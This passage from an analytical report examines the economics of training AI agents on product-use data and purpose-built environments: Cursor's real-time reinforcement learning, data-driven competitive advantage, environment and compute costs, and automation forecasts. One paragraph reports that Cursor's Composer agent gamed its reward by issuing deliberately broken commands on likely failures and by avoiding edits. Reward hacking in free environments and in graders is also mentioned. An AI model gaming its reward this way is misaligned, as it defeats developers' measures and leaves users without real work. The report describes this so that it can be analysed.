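A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10 per cent chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing in the second case. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and any further edits it leads to.

The training method needs responses to the model's current behaviour, so Cursor has to release each updated version before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the responses took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Reflection's model made 100 million attempts in its whole final run, though a Tab suggestion involves far less work than most of Reflection's tasks.

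The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, but the model interrupted them less often. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

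Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer may accept code whose bug appears a week later. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer was only interrupted.

### Training an agent on its users

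Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that simulated coding environments work well but that the person directing the agent is hard to simulate. Training on real conversations avoids that problem. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

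The company compared versions in an A/B test, giving each to a different group of users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, but small improvements could add up over many releases.

Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its reward system. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thus avoided a negative reward. Cursor then counted those attempts as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Without a fix, the share of responses that included edits would have fallen sharply.

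Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed when real users are trying to get work done. That is true if the reward captures what users want. In the second case it did not, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer jobs. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but someone who leaves an agent working all afternoon gives feedback only once, at the end.

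Cursor wrote both accounts, chose the measures and sells the product, so it has an interest in presenting its user data as valuable. So does its new owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. In July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.5, which they trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, among other material, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Musk had already credited Cursor data with marked improvements in Grok, as 鲍 reports in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

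Neither the price nor Grok's scores show the value of the data alone. Along with the data, SpaceX bought a business with a reported $2.7 billion in annualised revenue, and Grok 4.5 also had new environments and a broader mix of training material. Cursor left its own benchmark out of the published comparison because a copy of its codebase had accidentally gone into the training data.

### When one customer's data help another

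Hagiu and Wright analysed the competitive value of data from products in use in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020). In their model, two firms compete for customers over many periods, and each product improves as people use it. In *across-user learning*, data from one customer improve the product for everyone, as when data from drivers' phones improve traffic predictions in Google Maps. In *within-user learning*, data improve the product only for the customer who supplied them, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits.

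An assistant at the wholesaler could learn both within and across users. Learning that one haulier bills a month late would benefit only the wholesaler, while learning what forged bank details look like would benefit every customer. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave but gives the supplier no advantage in winning new ones, whereas across-user learning does. Hagiu and Wright find that a supplier with both is the hardest to displace, because customers know they will be reluctant to switch later and so prefer the product they expect others to choose.

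However, the firm with more data does not always win. A rival can initially charge less than its costs to gain customers and learn from them. In the model, the winner is the firm whose product creates more value over the whole future, with later years counting for less.

Suppose two firms sell products that are identical except for what they learn from use. The established firm has learned all it can, which adds $10 a year to its product's value for each customer. The new firm has no data but a better algorithm, so learning would add nothing in its first year, $4 in its second, $8 in its third and $12 in every later year. If both firms value next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's, the new firm's learning is worth as much as a steady $10.84 a year, and the new firm takes the market. At 90 per cent, its learning is worth only $9.76 a year, and the established firm keeps its customers.

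The model assumes that both firms know each other's learning curves and that the newcomer can afford the early losses. A real start-up may have neither the information nor the money, which would favour the established firm.

Amazon's sales forecasts provide evidence on what kind of data help. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used the company's proprietary data to test two ways of having more. Theory suggested that relative forecast errors would shrink at the rate

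1/√*N* + 1/√*T*

where *N* is the number of products and *T* is the number of periods for which a product has been on sale. Longer histories did improve the forecasts, but adding products made almost no difference. Last winter's sales of a coat help to predict this winter's, whereas the sales of a thousand kettles apparently do not. For this task, a retailer with a small range and long records could forecast its own sales about as well as a giant. The result concerns one company and one kind of prediction, and a different forecasting method might have learned more from other products.

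### A rival with a tenth of the data

Diminishing returns also limit the advantage of having more data, even when all of it is useful. Suppose a claims assistant's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases it has recorded. The market leader has a million cases and gets 2 per cent of new ones wrong. A rival with 100,000 cases has an error rate about 3.2 (√10) times as high. The table compares the leader, which gains a million cases a year, with a rival that gains as many and one that gains a tenth as many.

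| Time | Leader | Rival gaining as many cases | Rival gaining a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| After 1 year | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| After 3 years | 1.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| After 15 years | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

A rival that can match the leader's intake of data, perhaps by offering its product at a loss, has nearly caught up after a year. If it stays at a tenth of the leader's size, it always makes 3.2 times as many mistakes, but the gap in error rates narrows from 4.3 percentage points to 1.1. Customers may not notice a one-point difference in a tool that suggests wording, but they would care a great deal if each mistake could kill someone. Hagiu and Wright's example is collision-warning systems for cars, where moderate use might bring 90 per cent accuracy but the economic value lies in the last fraction of a per cent.

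Old data also lose value as customers' requests change. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a firm's stock of useful data as growing with use and shrinking at a constant rate. If 5 per cent of the stock goes stale each month, 54 per cent of today's data will still be useful in a year. When two firms' products are used equally, the difference between their stocks shrinks at the same rate.

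The model has a threshold that separates a stable market with several firms from one in which one firm takes everything. A rough calculation with the square-root rule shows how such a threshold arises. One per cent more data cuts errors by about 0.5 per cent. If that brings 0.25 per cent more use, and in time 0.25 per cent more data, each round adds a quarter as much data as the last, and the original 1 per cent gain grows to only 1.33 per cent. The gain would keep compounding only if 1 per cent fewer errors brought more than 2 per cent more use. Customers with long contracts, or with staff trained on one program, are unlikely to respond that strongly.

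More recent tests with language models suggest that product data matter less when the general model is already strong. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system that records which suggested replies staff prefer or adopt, their reasons, and any knowledge its documents lack. Training on these signals raised a 3-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score from 0.37 to 0.64. A different model with 32 billion parameters rose only from 0.67 to 0.68, and the effect on helpfulness was mixed with 70 billion parameters. A rival without the feedback could therefore have matched most of the small model's improvement by using a larger model.

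A small amount of data can also be enough to improve a system. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports substantial improvements in an assistant for staff at the chip company NVIDIA after targeted corrections that used little training data. This helps a firm automating its own work, but it makes a large stock of feedback less of an advantage.

### How rivals catch up

Cursor lost developers to Anthropic despite its lead in users. According to 鲍, Cursor at first accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue through its use of Claude models. Anthropic then released its own coding agent, Claude Code, which by February 2026 had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. By that time many developers were announcing that they had switched. Cursor was already training Tab on its users' responses, which may have slowed the losses but did not prevent them.

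Rivals can also copy the method. RLinf built its version of the loop by slightly modifying an existing open-source coding assistant, and GitHub uses reinforcement learning and frequent updates to train its own model for suggesting edits. Cursor's record of how its users responded is harder to copy.

A company may be able to recover some of what a competitor's model learned from product-use records through distillation, which means training one model on another's responses. IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls this a first-order competitive risk for technology suppliers. Musk has acknowledged under oath that his company xAI trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs in violation of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI cited that admission in August in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, which announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November.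 IDC notes that nobody has accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. A supplier can cut off a known rival, but it cannot easily keep its models' answers from rivals while selling access to the public.

Companies without users can buy practice material instead. The environment builders Barber and Denain interviewed often sell the same tasks to several developers, and charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights. A developer that wants to keep its lead has to pay that premium, and even then rivals can commission something similar. Yu and colleagues' loop for computer use, described earlier, needed no customers. Its final stage of reinforcement learning raised scores by about 15 points on each of two harder tests, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam.

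Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give later entrants a strong starting point. Cursor itself built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in Artificial Analysis' coding tests, Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings. It cost $0.44 a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

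### Leads that rest on private data

Composer 2.5's coding scores are weak evidence of how quickly rivals could catch up in work that depends on one company's records, because the scores come from tests that outside firms must be able to write and score. Most ways of catching up are less useful for such work. A rival cannot distil a bank's internal loan model if only the bank's staff can query it. An environment builder can copy the bank's software but not its record of defaults, and an open-weight model also starts without that record. A new lender that made its first loans today would wait three years for the full results, while the bank's records kept growing. A newcomer to driverless taxis would similarly need to drive its own miles to match Waymo's safety record.

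Google Search is an example of a lasting lead. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, uses it to argue that market power comes more from controlling the feedback loops that generate future data than from owning a large archive. A large user base also helps most with rare searches. But a US court found that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally, so data alone does not explain how long its lead lasted.

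Private data can also have close substitutes. Hagiu and Wright describe VAAK, a Tokyo start-up that trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video. Other start-ups could obtain similar footage fairly easily, so VAAK's advantage depended on how much it learned from each new shop.

In much office work, the customer controls the records and the AI supplier is not allowed to train on them. A supplier that serves 500 insurers under such contracts learns little more from their claims than one that serves five, and each insurer can give its files to a competing supplier's agent. No supplier would then gain a long lead from data, but nobody would pool the insurers' rare cases either, which could slow automation for all of them. Long leads are more likely where one company runs the service, keeps the records and is allowed to train on them, as Waymo does.

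## What a new domain costs in data and engineering

A supplier that is not allowed to train on its customers' files has to buy or build practice material for each domain (a field of work whose tasks share software, rules and know-how). Preparing this material for invoice reconciliation takes eight steps, some of which cost far less the second time.

| Step | For invoices | How often somebody has to do it |
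|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Listing the exceptions that take up staff time | Once per domain, and again when models outgrow the list |
| Building or copying software | Copies of accounting, email and warehouse programs | Once per program, for all domains that use it |
| Recruiting experts | Finding bookkeepers who have cleared exceptions at several firms | For each domain |
| Writing tasks and graders | Inventing an invoice, its paper trail and a test of the final posting | For each task |
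| Testing for exploits | Looking for ways to pass without matching the invoice | For each grader, and again for each stronger model |
| Training | Running reinforcement learning on the finished tasks | For each new model |
| Integration | Connecting the model to one firm's live accounts and rules | For each firm |
| Upkeep | Following new software versions and tax rates | As long as the model is in use |

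Copied software is the easiest part of an environment to reuse. A copy of an accounting program made for invoice tasks also works for payroll and tax tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies, which developers can reuse for later models. Expertise is harder to reuse because, although software engineers build the environment, people from the field usually design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what to reward.

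Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) describes how Handshake, a student recruitment site that also sells training data, enters a field such as oil and gas. Petroleum engineers rarely publish how they combined well data, old files and specialist software to reach a decision. Handshake therefore finds people who have done the job, rebuilds the files, software and tools they used, and then has these people design tasks that a grader can check.

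The engineering around the tasks also takes work. Mercor, another seller of expert-written tasks, describes this work in detail in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). Before training, its team read the models' failed attempts and traced many to faulty tools. One tool for editing slides returned nothing even when it had worked, and a PDF reader scrambled multi-column tables. Repairing such faults raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 per cent without any training.

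The team then trained on only 32 tasks to check that the model could learn them. The model struggled with tasks whose grader compared files before and after the attempt, until the team replaced the comparison tool. A developer that skipped these checks might have concluded that it needed more data.

### Prices for copies and tasks

A simple website copy costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel. One person interviewed by Barber and Denain estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, though in rare cases a very complex programming task can cost $20,000. Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter.

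Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 a task in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He explained that a task taking an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin.

Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu reports that a recording of how someone used a product sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a recording of a complete piece of work sells for up to about 10,000 yuan ($1,500).

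These prices are all for work done on a computer. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. If each attempt at a task took one $500 experiment, 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost $32 million.

### The compute spent on each task

Developers also pay for the compute that a model uses while practising. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this for long tasks. They assumed that one attempt produces 500,000 tokens and priced these at $15 per million, the rate that customers paid for text from Grok 4. An attempt then costs $7.50. If a training run includes 64 attempts at each task, and the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is

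500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

Mechanize argues that a developer would be foolish to spend only $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of compute, because a poor task wastes the compute too. In August 2025 it predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars a task within about a year. The most expensive tasks now cost that much, though many still cost far less. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers accept the argument.

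One critic agreed with the direction of the argument but thought the figure much too high. The critic estimated that each attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that a task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts, which gives $10 to $1,000 a task. Developers train on many short tasks as well as long ones, and customers could easily pay three times the developer's compute cost for tokens.

The number of attempts may also be too high. Xiaomi and Mercor both use groups of 16 attempts per task, and using 16 instead of 64 lowers the estimate to $600. But some attempts are now longer than Erdil and colleagues assumed. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that used about 2 million tokens per attempt at office tasks. Much of that was reading large files, which is cheaper than writing. At $0.50 per million, the lowest price the paper gives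 for text the underlying model reads, 2 million tokens would cost $1.

A real training run provides a better check. Foody said in his talk that training an open model, GLM-4.7, on 1,800 tasks took about $500,000 of compute, or about $280 a task. Five such runs would cost about $1,400 a task. A frontier model would probably cost more per run, so a lifetime compute cost of $300 to $2,400 per task seems plausible.

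### A budget for invoices

Suppose a developer wants a model that can reconcile invoices at any wholesaler, and buys 1,000 tasks and ten environments. Both counts are assumptions, chosen to give an order-of-magnitude estimate. The table also shows the cost of 10,000 tasks and of repeating the exercise for about 900 US occupations, roughly the number that Aggarwal and colleagues covered in their survey of software.

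| Item | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, at $200 to $2,000 | $0.2–2 million | $2–20 million |
| Ten environments, at $20,000 to $300,000 | $0.2–3 million | $0.2–3 million |
| Compute, at $2,400 a task | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| **Total for invoices** | **$2.8–7.4 million** | **$26–47 million** |
| Total for 900 occupations | $2.5–6.7 billion | $24–42 billion |
| Total for 900 occupations, with compute at $320 a task | $0.6–4.8 billion | $4.9–24 billion |

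The last row uses the critic's upper price of $1 an attempt and Mechanize's 320 attempts. At that price, compute makes up between a third and six-sevenths of the 1,000-task budget and more than half of the 10,000-task budget.

The totals for 900 occupations overstate the cost of software because they include 9,000 separate environments, which would cost $2.7 billion at $300,000 each. At that price, faithful copies of all of the roughly 488 products on Aggarwal and colleagues' longer list would cost about $146 million, if suppliers could copy them. AI agents may soon build many of them more cheaply.

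The budget also leaves out integration, which could be the largest cost. If an engineer needs two weeks to connect the model to one wholesaler's accounts, at $5,000 a week, connecting 1,000 wholesalers would cost $10 million, more than the whole 1,000-task budget. Connecting later customers would not be much cheaper unless the engineers automated the work.

Tasks also need upkeep after they are built. In September, Mercor (2026) released a revised version of APEX-Agents, its test of banking, consulting and legal work, with new task wording, tools and environments. The revised test no longer rewards noncommittal answers. At the prices above, replacing a quarter of the 1,000 invoice tasks each year would cost $50,000 to $500,000 annually.

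### Current spending on data and compute

The revenue of data companies gives a rough idea of how much developers already spend. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to an investigation by The Information summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). By June its monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and it expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Handshake's AI business brings in about $1 billion a year, and Kourabi and Patel put its rival Surge AI close to $1 billion in January. OOAK, a newer company that sells real company records for training agents, has passed a revenue run rate of $100 million, according to *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate on a $3.7m seed* (Dina, 2026).

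Together these revenues come to about $4.1 billion a year. The sum leaves out other suppliers and the developers' own data teams, but includes work other than environments, such as testing finished models. Excluding compute, the 1,000-task budget for 900 occupations would be $0.4 to $4.5 billion, or one to thirteen months of that revenue. The 10,000-task budget would be $2 to $21 billion, or six months to five years of it.

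Chinese developers spend less. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. The estimate covers all kinds of data work and comes from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

Spending on compute is far larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. That is almost ten times the combined revenue of the four data companies. In the first half of the year it spent $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

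Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Spending $1 billion would equal about 5 per cent of the roughly $19 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that compute serves customers, so environments would be a larger share of the cost of training. The critic of Mechanize's estimate expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because they can increase compute purchases much faster than environment purchases. These figures are compatible with that view, but Anthropic has not published the breakdown of compute spending needed to test it.

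### How many tasks are enough

Most of the results for particular professional fields come from Mercor, which has an interest in showing that its tasks work. In January, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled an open model's pass rate on APEX-Agents and tripled it in corporate law. A month later, the company Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks and raised its corporate law score from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent.

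Mercor argued in January that the gains were nearly linear and would probably continue with more data. But its chart tracked scores over the course of training. To measure the effect of more tasks, Mercor would have to train the same model in the same way on data sets of different sizes.

Mercor's September guide reports results for a larger model, with 397 billion parameters. Training on 1,928 tasks across three fields, or about 640 a field, raised its pass rate on 480 separate test tasks from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. Some of the improvement carried over to other work, since both models that Mercor trained also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The large model improved most in management consulting and the small one in corporate law, although both trained on the same tasks.

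A few hundred tasks per field can therefore produce a clear improvement, but not a model that a law firm could leave to work alone. The 397-billion-parameter model scored 27 per cent, so it still fails almost three tasks in four. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model on the revised version of the test, scored 68.6 per cent and still fails nearly a third. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the test versions differ.

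A developer may also buy far more tasks than its model learns from. Surge AI reports that when it gave a reward only for complete success, a 122-billion-parameter model earned one on 16.8 per cent of training tasks in four attempts each, and a 35-billion-parameter model on 2.4 per cent. If the developer had paid $2,000 a task, each task that gave the larger model any reward would have cost about $11,900. More attempts would have produced more successes. Surge AI instead gave partial credit for each criterion met, and the larger model then earned some reward on 82.7 per cent of tasks. Partial credit carries the risk seen earlier with the sodium bicarbonate question, where an unsafe answer outscored a safe one.

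Practice in one domain may reduce the number of tasks needed in the next. In a separate experiment, Surge AI trained the 122-billion-parameter model on documents, spreadsheets and web research, with no programming tasks, and its scores on software engineering tests also rose. The budget for 900 occupations leaves out this effect, so it could be several times too high if the effect holds for occupations in general. The result calls for some caution, because Surge AI sells environments and models already learn a lot about programming in their general training.

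General training runs use more tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks for its V3.2 model. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, used 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks available in 147 environments, an average of about 200 per environment. Their software chose the environments where scores were changing fastest, and returned most often to tasks where some attempts did much better than others. Over 200 training steps, the model's average score on 16 separate benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. Its score on FrontierFinance rose from 24.1 to 41.5 per cent, but its scores on four of the 16 fell or stayed level.

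That result suggests a developer can make progress with a small, well-chosen part of a large collection. It does not show that 200 tasks are enough for a domain, because the 147 environments overlap and the model trained on all of them together. Wang and colleagues' computer-use model was still improving with 12,000 tasks. Zarov and colleagues also found problems in nearly all the free environments they used, including reward hacking, incomplete instructions and missing solutions, and had to do significant work to make them usable.

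### Money, supervision or time

Cost is unlikely to stop a leading developer from covering the larger office occupations. The 1,000-task budget for all 900 occupations, including compute, is at most 17 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year. The 10,000-task budget could match or exceed that annual spending, but a developer would spread it over several years and start with the most valuable occupations.

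A budget of $7.4 million equals a year's pay for about 120 clerks at $60,000 each. A developer could recover that by automating a trade with 50,000 clerks, but not one with 50 specialists, unless the model had already learned most of the job from training on other work.

Expert supervision is a tighter limit. If each task takes ten hours of an expert's time, 900,000 tasks take 9 million hours. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to Foody. At that rate, they would need about 11 months for 900,000 tasks and nine years for 9 million. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported that the people who manage the experts and check their work are even scarcer.

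Foody argues that models cannot take over this work at the frontier, because a developer's best model cannot reliably write the criteria that would reveal its own mistakes and might get half of them wrong. He sells expert labour, but his argument fits Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that an auditor running on the same model as the builder missed faults that a different model caught. Most developers are working on a model weaker than one that already exists, and the stronger model can write tasks for it.

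Supervision limits how fast developers can expand more than how far they can go. Mercor's annualised revenue went from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, and Handshake's AI business grew from nothing to about $1 billion in little more than a year. With a fixed supply of competent experts, the industry could have grown this quickly only if most of the growth came from higher prices, but Mercor's expert hours were rising too.

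Tasks may also become more expensive as models improve. Foody expects developers to move on to tasks that take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If an expert has to do a 100-hour task once to write the reference answer, that answer costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. A thousand of them would cost $15 million, about twice the upper estimate for the whole invoice budget. Foody also says most people he asks put the share of their work that involves other people at 60 or 70 per cent, while he thinks only about 1 per cent of tests measure this. To close that gap, environments would need realistic simulated colleagues, which the prices above do not include.

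Calendar time matters less for ordinary office work, because many experts can write tasks at once. On 23 January Mercor published results with fewer than 1,000 tasks, and on 24 February it published results with almost 2,000, though it may have begun the extra tasks earlier. Some steps still have to happen in order. Experts cannot test a task until the copied software works, and engineers cannot look for exploits until a grader exists. Kourabi and Patel also say experts' contracts typically last at least a quarter. A new office domain might therefore take three to nine months, most of it spent on repairs, before the first customer connects its accounts.

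A bigger budget would not make slow outcomes arrive sooner. The supplier pays the wholesaler's rebate each December, so a trial that follows real invoices through to settlement would still take up to a year.

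## Data and environments in forecasts of automation

A forecast based only on compute leaves out delays such as a three-year wait for loan outcomes or nine months spent building practice tasks. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model treats software and compute, but not data or environments, as inputs to AI development. This omission could bias the forecast either way. The transition from AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it would take longer than predicted if data are slow to gather, and less time if developers can increase the supply quickly.

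Davidson suggests that a fuller framework could use a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data and environments. As in the existing model, investment would rise as AI became more valuable, and AI would take over part of the work, in this case gathering data. But Davidson noted in 2023 that the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. Judging by Mercor's revenue, spending on expert-written tasks now grows much faster than that, though revenue doesn't measure how much of the material was good.

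In the published forecast, Davidson accounted for data by adjusting the simulation results by eye. One adjustment lengthened transitions by about 30 per cent to cover delays in using AI for AI research, the time people need to move to other work, and the unmodelled work of developing AI, such as gathering data. Another put about 10 per cent more probability on a transition of under a year, mainly because capabilities might jump suddenly.

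| | Simulation | After Davidson's adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Median | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th percentile | 7.6 years | 10 years |

The two adjustments nearly cancel out at the median, and the transition is longer mainly at the slow end. Even if data accounted for the entire 30 per cent, this would add only about ten months to a 2.9-year transition.

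### Three ways to add data to a forecast

Davidson's basic estimate divides a distance by a speed:

years = gap in effective compute / growth in effective compute per year

Suppose the gap is four factors of ten and effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is about the current rate, so the transition takes four years. If each factor of ten adds the same share of tasks, AI can do 20 per cent of tasks in year 0, 40 per cent in year 1, and all of them in year 4. This simplifies Davidson's own curve, in which each factor of ten adds more tasks than the one before.

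*A fixed delay* adds some time *d* after compute reaches the threshold for a task:

date = compute date + *d*

If every domain needs a year of building environments and connecting systems, AI can do 20 per cent of tasks in year 1 instead of year 0, and all of them in year 5 instead of year 4. The transition still takes four years. Its length changes only if the delay differs between domains. If the earliest domain needed six months and the last needed two and a half years, the transition would take six years. If AI became so good at building environments that the last domains needed less time than the first, it would take less than four. Davidson similarly argues that AI's effects arrive more suddenly if organisations take longer to adopt weak systems than strong ones.

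*A required input* makes both compute and data necessary, so the later of the two dates decides:

date = the later of (compute date, data date)

The table applies this to five invented domains, each worth a fifth of all cognitive work.

| Domain | Compute is sufficient | Data are ready | AI can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Year 0 | Already | Year 0 |
| Customer support | Year 1 | Already | Year 1 |
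| Bookkeeping | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Contract law | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Small-business lending | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 7 |

The transition now takes seven years, and only lending determines when it ends. A forecast based on compute would correctly predict that AI can do 80 per cent of the work in year 3, but its date for the remaining 20 per cent would be three years too early. If compute grew twice as fast, AI could do customer support half a year sooner and contract law a year sooner, but the dates for bookkeeping and lending would not change.

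Treating data as a required input differs from treating it as a delay, because people can gather data while compute is still growing. A lender, for example, can start keeping better records today. Practice tasks are harder to prepare in advance, because a model learns little from tasks it almost never passes, and nobody knows exactly which tasks will suit a model that doesn't exist yet. Some of that preparation therefore has to wait until compute is nearly sufficient, so a realistic formula would take the later of the dates when data and compute become sufficient and add a delay.

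*A substitutable input* lets compute make up for missing data. One version replaces effective compute with a combined input *Q*:

*Q* = *C*^0.7 × *D*^0.3

*C* is effective compute and *D* is data. If a domain has a tenth of the data assumed in setting the threshold, *Q* is lower by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. To restore *Q*, a developer needs 10^(0.3/0.7), or about 2.7, times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this takes about 0.4 years.

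The same formula produces both of the outcomes Davidson describes. If *Q* has to grow by four factors of ten, then

years = 4 / (0.7 × growth of *C* + 0.3 × growth of *D*)

with growth measured in factors of ten a year. If both inputs grow by one factor of ten, the transition takes four years. If data stay fixed it takes 5.7 years, and if data grow by two factors of ten a year it takes 3.1.

The next table compares the approaches. Its last row assumes that the data shortage increases steadily across domains, from none in the first to a thousandfold shortage in the last.

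| Assumption | 20 per cent of tasks | 100 per cent of tasks | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |
| One-year delay everywhere | Year 1 | Year 5 | 4 years |
| Data required, as in the five domains | Year 0 | Year 7 | 7 years |
| Substitutable, tenfold shortage everywhere | Year 0.4 | Year 4.4 | 4 years |
| Substitutable, shortage rising to a thousandfold | Year 0 | Year 5.3 | 5.3 years |

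The exponents 0.7 and 0.3 are illustrative. If they were equal, making up for a tenfold shortage would take ten times the compute, or a year. If they were reversed, it would take about 215 times the compute, or 2.3 years. The formula becomes less believable as the shortage grows. Under the formula, enough compute can make up for any shortage of data except a total lack of it. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, however, a developer with a fixed stock of text eventually gains almost nothing from a larger model.

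A single job can involve all three relationships. At the wholesaler, compute can substitute for data in the timber conversion, the telephone rebate is a required input, and connecting the model to the accounts causes a delay that recurs with each new customer.

These calculations take the growth of compute as given. In Davidson's model, that growth depends partly on automation, because AI that does some of the research speeds up the rest. This makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast as it would be with human effort alone. If a lack of data delayed the automation of AI research, effective compute would also grow more slowly, and every later milestone would come later than forecast.

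Automation could also reduce later data problems. *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that automating one task can standardise the workflow around it, making neighbouring tasks easier to automate, so compute thresholds should fall over time. Davidson left this out to keep the model simple. Including it would make very slow transitions less likely, since each round of automation would make the next easier. It would also make very sudden transitions less likely, because an AI system would need more compute to take over every task before earlier automation had standardised the workflows.

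### Data as a by-product of work

The formulas above take the supply of data as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, instead build an economic model in which ordinary work produces it. The economy consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. "Machines" here means what economists call capital, including AI chips. Machines' productivity at task *i* is

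productivity = *fᵢ* × *Dᵢ*^η

*Dᵢ* is the stock of data about the task, and *fᵢ* measures how well machines can use those data. A task whose results are easy to check might have a high *fᵢ*. The exponent η, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the returns to data. If η is 0.2, which the paper uses in its numerical examples, machines need 32 times as much data to become twice as productive.

The stock of data grows with production:

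*Dᵢ* now = *Dᵢ* at the start + all output of task *i* since then

Work by people and work by machines add equally to the data. For example, when an insurance clerk settles a claim, the record adds to the data that may later allow a machine to settle one. Firms use machines for a task once machines are cheaper than people, which depends on wages, the price of machine time and what the machines can do. This differs from a compute threshold because a task can go back to people if machine time becomes more expensive relative to wages.

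The remaining parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between the outputs of different tasks. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of one task's output raises its relative use by about 2 per cent. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements. For example, an insurer still has to assess claims even if marketing becomes cheaper.

### Separate data

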